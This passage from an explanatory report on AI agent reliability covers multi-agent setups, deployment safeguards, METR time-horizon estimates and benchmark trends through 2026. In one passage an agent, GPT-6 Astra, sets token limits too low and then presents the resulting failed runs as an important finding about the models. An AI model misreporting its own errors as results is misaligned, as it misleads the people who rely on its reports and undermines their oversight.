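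The fixed budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task itself. Anthropic's research system, by contrast, uses far more tokens than a single agent would. The Google and MIT study is therefore good evidence that dividing a small budget among several agents often makes results worse, but it doesn't show whether extra agents are worthwhile when the budget is much larger.

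Groups may also do badly because of how they share information. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains from adding agents up to 128. The agents publish what they find in a shared store and build on each other's messages, without anyone assigning jobs. The researchers attribute the poor results of other large groups to the lack of a limit on how much each agent has to read. An agent that fails publishes nothing, so the others don't have to wait for it, and the system kept working even when each agent was absent for four steps in every five. One of the tests was web research, where many agents can search at once, and a shared store probably wouldn't help three agents build one wall.

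MAKER also makes many calls to a model, but its calls all answer the same small question and the harness compares the answers. In their study, Kim and colleagues joined the separate agents' answers together without comparing them. Extra agents are more likely to improve reliability if something can choose between their answers.

### Limits that the agent can't override

Developers who deployed agents in 2025 relied mostly on much simpler measures. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in use or in pilot tests. Reliability was the developers' biggest technical problem, and most dealt with it by giving their agents less freedom.

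Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with a fixed order of steps. For example, an agent that helps doctors get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Errors have much less chance to compound over so few steps.

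Teams also prevented agents from taking dangerous actions. One agent that investigates faults in computer systems can read the live system but can't change it, so it writes a report for an engineer. Other agents make their changes in a separate test environment, where a program checks the changes before they go live. Some agents have only the permissions of the person using them. If they are set up correctly, these limits work however badly the model behaves, but they can't help an agent choose well among the actions it is allowed to take.

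The rest of the harness affects reliability too, as the differences between harnesses in ShellBench suggest. Changing the model can undo work on the harness. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed found that newer models broke workflows they had tuned for an older one, so they had to keep the older model running alongside the newer ones.

The survey can't show how much any of these measures helps, because it covers only systems that reached at least a pilot and doesn't compare the same agent with and without a limit. The answers also date from 2025, and developers may have given newer models more freedom since then.

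### People who approve the work

Pan and colleagues found that 74% of developers relied on people to check their agents' work, though only 31 answered that question. Some teams have a second model score each answer, send the low-scoring ones to an expert and spot-check the rest. The spot checks are important because the second model's scores may be a poor guide to which answers are wrong, as agents' own confidence often was in the Princeton study.

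Approval works only if the person checks what they are approving. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft circulated for comment, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that a bank should not be able to claim that people supervise an agent if its records show them approving everything by reflex. Where a person has to approve each important action, they want the agent to show exactly what the action will affect. If the request reads "Ask Northgate Hotel to refund £312 for invoice 2291" instead of "Approve step 6?", the office manager has a chance to remember that the bank is already reversing the other payment.

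An agent that asked for approval at every step would also save little work. An office manager who had to approve the reading of all 49 receipts might as well read them without the agent. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

### Minimum scores before release

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere can't make up for. The US aviation regulator, for example, has a target of one catastrophic error per billion hours of flight.

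Hsu and colleagues use the same idea to propose a rule for releasing agents. Each agent would have a profile that states how independently it works, where it works, which actions it may take, which controls apply to it and the minimum performance scores it must meet. An agent that failed a safety minimum would not get a profile, however well it did on average. Changing an agent's model, tools or permissions could suspend all or part of its profile until someone retested the agent.

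Requiring minimum scores is hard to argue against in principle, but the tests could be very expensive. Supporting a claimed success rate of 99.9% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. A company that changes its model every few months would have to repeat much of this testing each time. Minimum scores are therefore practical for moderate targets and for agents whose tasks are cheap to repeat and check. For the rarest and worst failures, blocking the action is safer than measuring how often the agent would take it.

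### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they make agents more reliable.

| Remedy | Evidence | Does it need a checkable answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verifier | Very strong where the verifier is sound, as with formal proofs and plans | Yes |
| Permissions and other hard limits | Strong for the actions they block, but with little measurement of their effect on overall success | No |
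| Very small steps with a vote | A flawless run of over a million steps, but on one puzzle | No, but right answers have to match |
| Training on recovery | Controlled tests with modest gains, on small models | Yes, to decide the rewards |
| More agents | A large controlled study with big gains on some work and big losses on other work | No, though it helps to be able to compare the results |
| Human approval | Very common in practice, but the survey didn't measure its effect | No, but a person has to be able to judge the action |
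| Self-review without new evidence | Weak, and sometimes harmful | No |

Hard limits rank second because their effect doesn't depend on the model. If the office manager gives the receipts agent read-only access to the spreadsheet, the agent can't edit it, even if the instruction not to is missing from a summary. Code can check that the report accounts for all 50 payments. Neither measure can define what counts as a duplicate, so the manager should approve that definition before the agent starts.

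## Are the failures becoming rarer?

A better model could make some of these remedies unnecessary, so developers need to know how fast agents are improving. Improvement can mean that agents can do longer tasks, that they fail less often at the same task, or that their failures become easier to predict. An office manager who reconciles receipts every month gains little from an agent that can now do week-long projects, unless it also misreads fewer receipts or flags those it may have misread.

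### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements of progress come from METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it:

1. Skilled professionals do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
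2. The agent attempts each task six times, and people review suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, then finds the length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, success is 1/2. For 80% success, (t/h)ᵇ must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is 0.5.

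METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people doing them start with no knowledge of the project, so an hour in these tests is closer to an hour of a new employee's time than an experienced one's.

A 27-hour horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at once. By that rule, reading 49 receipts is one very short task done 49 times, although searching for duplicates requires all the results together.

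### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour.

Progress was slower before, with time horizons on software tasks doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including METR's time horizon. The trend was two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for earlier ones. The fourth measure, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not show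 strong evidence of acceleration.

The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. Someone who chooses a research direction, for example, may wait months to find out whether it was a good choice.

METR found that models are weaker at work that calls for judgement, but improving. Its staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain difficult to establish, so the doubling time of 3.6 months shouldn't be applied to them.

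### Are the 80% horizons growing as fast?

An agent that fails half the time isn't much use without supervision, so the 80% horizon is more relevant to most work. The o3 and GPT-5 rows in this table are METR's original figures, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The other two rows are METR's estimates as of February 2026, from a revised set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
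|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

For all four models, the ratio is higher than the 3.1 that a constant failure rate predicts.

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 220-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold. The 50% horizon therefore doubled every four and a half months, and the 80% horizon about every five. METR describes the two trends as very similar, which is fair over three years. But in the ten months between o3 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew ninefold and the 80% horizon only threefold.

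That recent gap may not be real. Cotra gives a later estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 5.3 hours, the ratio would be about five, similar to the ratios for o3 and GPT-5. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a comment on earlier METR results, likewise argued that chance could explain the numbers and that the evidence for a widening gap was weak.

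The curve may also have made Opus 4.6 look less reliable on short tasks than it was. With the February figures, the curve predicts a success rate of 80% to 89% on tasks of 16 minutes to an hour, but the model succeeded on 94% of METR's tasks of roughly that length. A curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit every task length well, and the poor fit matters more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% one.

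If the 50% horizon is still 5 to 14 times as long as the 80% horizon, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of roughly two to five hours. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be almost nine hours. These calculations use older ratios, so they are only a rough guide to the newest models.

### What a longer horizon does for the same task

A longer horizon should also mean fewer failures on tasks that agents could already attempt, and METR's curve shows roughly how many fewer. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon rises from one hour to 27 hours and the curve keeps the same shape. Its failure rate on one-hour tasks then falls from 50% to about 16% if b is 0.5, or to about 7% if b is 0.8. The figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 imply values of b close to these. A horizon 27 times longer therefore makes failures on one-hour tasks only about three to seven times rarer.

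For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the failure rate is roughly (t/h)ᵇ. Each doubling of the horizon cuts failures on such tasks by 29% to 43%. Making these failures ten times rarer takes about four to seven doublings, or 15 to 24 months at METR's current estimate of the doubling rate.

By this estimate, an agent that fails at one short task in ten today would fail at one in 100 in about one and a half to two years. That would be fast progress by the standards of most engineering, but slower than if reliability doubled every 3.6 months. The calculation assumes that METR's trend continues and that its curve holds at high success rates, where it is least certain.

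### Successive models on unchanged tasks

A more direct test is to give each new model the same tasks. Corrêa and colleagues did this with 360 formal planning problems, and the number solved rose from 20 for GPT-4.1 to 245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has 60 office and web tasks that use real tools. Examples include negotiating a meeting time over several rounds of email and finding contradictions in search results. All the scores below come from the same harness, OpenClaw.

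| Developer | Older model | Middle model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 50.3% | GPT-5.5: 58.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 67.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 51.6% | Claude Opus 4.7: 62.2% | Claude Opus 4.8: 64.7% |
| Zhipu AI | GLM 5: 42.6% | GLM 5.1: 48.2% | GLM 5.2: 54.2% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 30.8% | Kimi K2.7 Code: 46.9% | Kimi K3: 54.5% |

Every developer's scores in the table improved at each step. From each developer's oldest model to its newest, the share of marks lost fell by between a fifth and a third. The scores include partial credit, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.2% isn't necessarily the share of tasks it finished. New models aren't always better, as Claude Fable 5 scored 62.0%, slightly less than Opus 4.7.

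Progress can be much faster on a task with fixed rules. Epoch AI reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Unlike a game, many office tasks have no built-in signal of whether the model has succeeded.

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results as they would an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

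Partial success can be hard to use. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, and someone who read only the report might have believed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of the test with those two models and four others, in which again none met the employee standard. But Epoch AI had already removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

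### Freelance and professional projects

Agents score much lower on complete professional projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment under the post by Hong and colleagues, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Work below a professional standard accounted for 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete or badly formed files for 35.7%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well agents perform in late 2026.

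In June 2026, the University of California, Berkeley published Agents' Last Exam, a set of 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. The assignments include legal filings, financial models and designs for manufactured parts, and each would take a person hours to weeks. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), an agent received credit only if its finished work was complete and correct.

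GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness did best, completing 26.2% of the assignments. On the hardest group, which requires an agent to keep track of many steps and get every part right, it completed 8.6%, compared with an average of 2.6% across all systems. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed none of the hardest group. One configuration used 763 million tokens, at a cost of $630, and succeeded 2.9% of the time.

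The Berkeley results come from a single round of testing, so they don't contradict the improvement on WildClawBench. They show that agents were far from replacing professionals in mid-2026, but not how fast the gap is closing. All-or-nothing marking can also hide progress on long assignments. If an agent's success rate on each part of a 20-part assignment rose from 50% to 80%, it would still complete only about 1% of such assignments. A rise from 90% to 95% would increase the completion rate from 12% to 36%.

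### Requests from employees inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well their agents handle requests from their own employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that these figures are far below what METR's trend suggests. Naam's comparisons imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam compares these figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours; the estimate converts scores on Epoch AI's general index into time horizons. A simpler calculation doubles Opus 4.6's one-hour 80% horizon from February every 3.6 months, which gives about four hours by September, still 20 times OpenAI's figure. When Naam matches the estimates to the models the companies used, the gap is 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times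 for Google. The gap is large in all of these comparisons, but 133 times is probably too high.

Some of the gap may come from requests that no agent could complete, a possibility Naam lists among readers' objections. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length.

OpenAI's agents reportedly finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably around two hours. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes would be about a tenth of that. Success seems to fall quite slowly as tasks get longer, and agents also fail at many short tasks, which suggests that many failures have little to do with length. For example, a vague instruction or a missing password can make an agent fail at a ten-minute task.

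METR also found in its own research that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. An automatic test might pass code that a colleague would send back because it has no documentation.

### Are the failures easier to predict?

The evidence that agents' failures are becoming more predictable is much weaker. In the Princeton study, reliability improved less than accuracy. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts, but it passed only 48.8% of tasks on all three attempts.

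METR had models attempt the same tasks repeatedly. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably, which leaves ten, or just over half, with mixed results. The newer model could do much longer tasks, but its results on them were, if anything, harder to predict. This can't establish a trend, because there were only 19 tasks and "reliably" is undefined.

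On a fixed task, unpredictable failures must become rarer as accuracy approaches 100%, but those that remain may be harder to anticipate. Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Knowing when to check an agent's judgement is harder for a user than learning to check its arithmetic.

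### What distorts the trends

Tests stop being informative once models solve nearly all the tasks. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) wrote that only about 230 tasks covered the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took over 30 hours. As a result, estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. With so few long tasks, one or two successes could change an estimate substantially.

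Adding harder tasks solves this problem but makes comparisons over time less exact. An increase from 59 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 means one doubling about every four months, slightly slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months. The two horizons come from different tasks, so the difference in doubling times may not be meaningful.

The choice of curve can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours. METR still put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because failing every task of two to four hours lowered the whole curve.

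Estimates of how long tasks take people add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that makes every task look longer raises the horizons of old and new models together. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had stronger people do the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

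Equal increases in human time also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Growth from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. This makes the early part of METR's trend look more impressive than it was, but later growth has been over lengths where longer tasks are harder.

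Changing the harness can have as much effect as changing the model. On WildClawBench, MiMo V2 Pro scored 29.9% in Claude Code and 48.1% in Hermes Agent, a bigger difference than the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also replaced its testing software when it revised its tasks in January. METR (2026) reports that it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and that the new results generally fell within the old margins of error, so the switch probably didn't create the trend.

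A test that never changes has the opposite weakness, because its answers can leak into training data. WildClawBench hides its answers from an agent until the agent has finished. But in August its creators published complete records of models doing all 60 tasks, partly for use in training. Later models may score higher because they have learned from those records. In October, Epoch AI judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

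Some distortions make agents look worse than they are. If researchers build a test from tasks that current models fail, scores will start low however capable the models are. Removing tasks that models have mastered also lowers scores. Epoch AI's average of 65% would presumably have been higher with the chart-making task included, so a reader who follows only the average would miss the clearest case of progress.

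### The case for rapid improvement

Forecasters who know the field well have underestimated agents. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the prediction much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the January prediction, but the newer tasks are harder, so it's unclear which forecast was better.

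Cotra also argues that time horizons may understate what agents can do. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although those tasks had unusually precise specifications. Very long projects also tend to divide into smaller ones, so a team can share a month of work on an online shop in a way that it couldn't share an hour of debugging. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project while others carried out the pieces, and there might be no limit on how long the project could be. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that written instructions don't capture.

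AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

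If that is right, forecasts based on the past rate will be too cautious. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if capabilities are improving twice as fast, agents wouldn't necessarily become more consistent twice as fast.

### The case that reliability holds agents back

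Rabanser and colleagues accept that capabilities have risen quickly, but they argue that reliability has improved much less and will remain a barrier unless developers work on it directly. They chose their measures before running the experiments so that an expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice. In their first set of results, they tentatively considered only two of the twelve measures solved.

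They think this could help explain why agents have changed the economy only gradually while their benchmark scores have risen quickly. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name is just annoying, because a programmer reviews its suggestions. When a company lets an agent deal with customers unsupervised, nobody checks the agent's work, so the failure rate has to be much lower before the company can use it.

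Hong and colleagues similarly argue that work that is 65% right can still be useful, but someone has to find and correct the other 35%, which takes up part of the time saved. On this view, the economic benefit should arrive suddenly for each task, when agents become reliable enough that people can stop checking their work. Years of steady improvement before then would hardly affect a company's accounts.

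The idea that unreliability limits adoption fits the facts, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability is only one possible cause and that human and organisational obstacles also matter. Developers surveyed by Pan and colleagues called reliability their biggest technical problem, but the survey didn't compare it with legal or organisational problems.

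### Where the two sides disagree

Views on the pace of improvement differ less than they seem to. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last. METR's curve implies much the same, with each tenfold reduction on short tasks taking 15 to 24 months. At that rate, an agent with a 90% success rate would reach 99.9% in two and a half to four years. That is arguably fast, but too slow for a bank that wants an agent to make payments unsupervised within a year.

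Optimists and skeptics disagree about whether METR's trend applies to ordinary work. Optimists expect improvement on checkable tasks to carry over to other work, perhaps after a delay, and can point to the better ratings for test design. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on employees' requests grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is too little to establish a trend, and employees may have given better models harder work. The best test would be to run the same sample of real requests, with the impossible ones removed, on each new model.

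They also differ on how much reliability people need. Cotra's argument about very long projects depends on agents that do 80-hour tasks consistently, and a 50% horizon of 80 hours wouldn't be enough. If a project has ten such tasks and nobody checks them, an agent that succeeds at each one half the time would complete about one project in 1,000. If each task had a good test, the agent could retry the ones it failed and would need about 20 attempts to complete all ten. Software projects often have such tests, which may be why people who work mainly with software tend to be more optimistic.

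If unreliability is what holds adoption back, companies should start to use agents for a task soon after agents can do it nearly every time. Epoch AI's partial automation of its charts fits that prediction, although it is one task at one small organisation. If companies were slow to hand over tasks even after agents had become dependable at them, something else would have to explain the delay, such as regulation or the cost of reorganising work.
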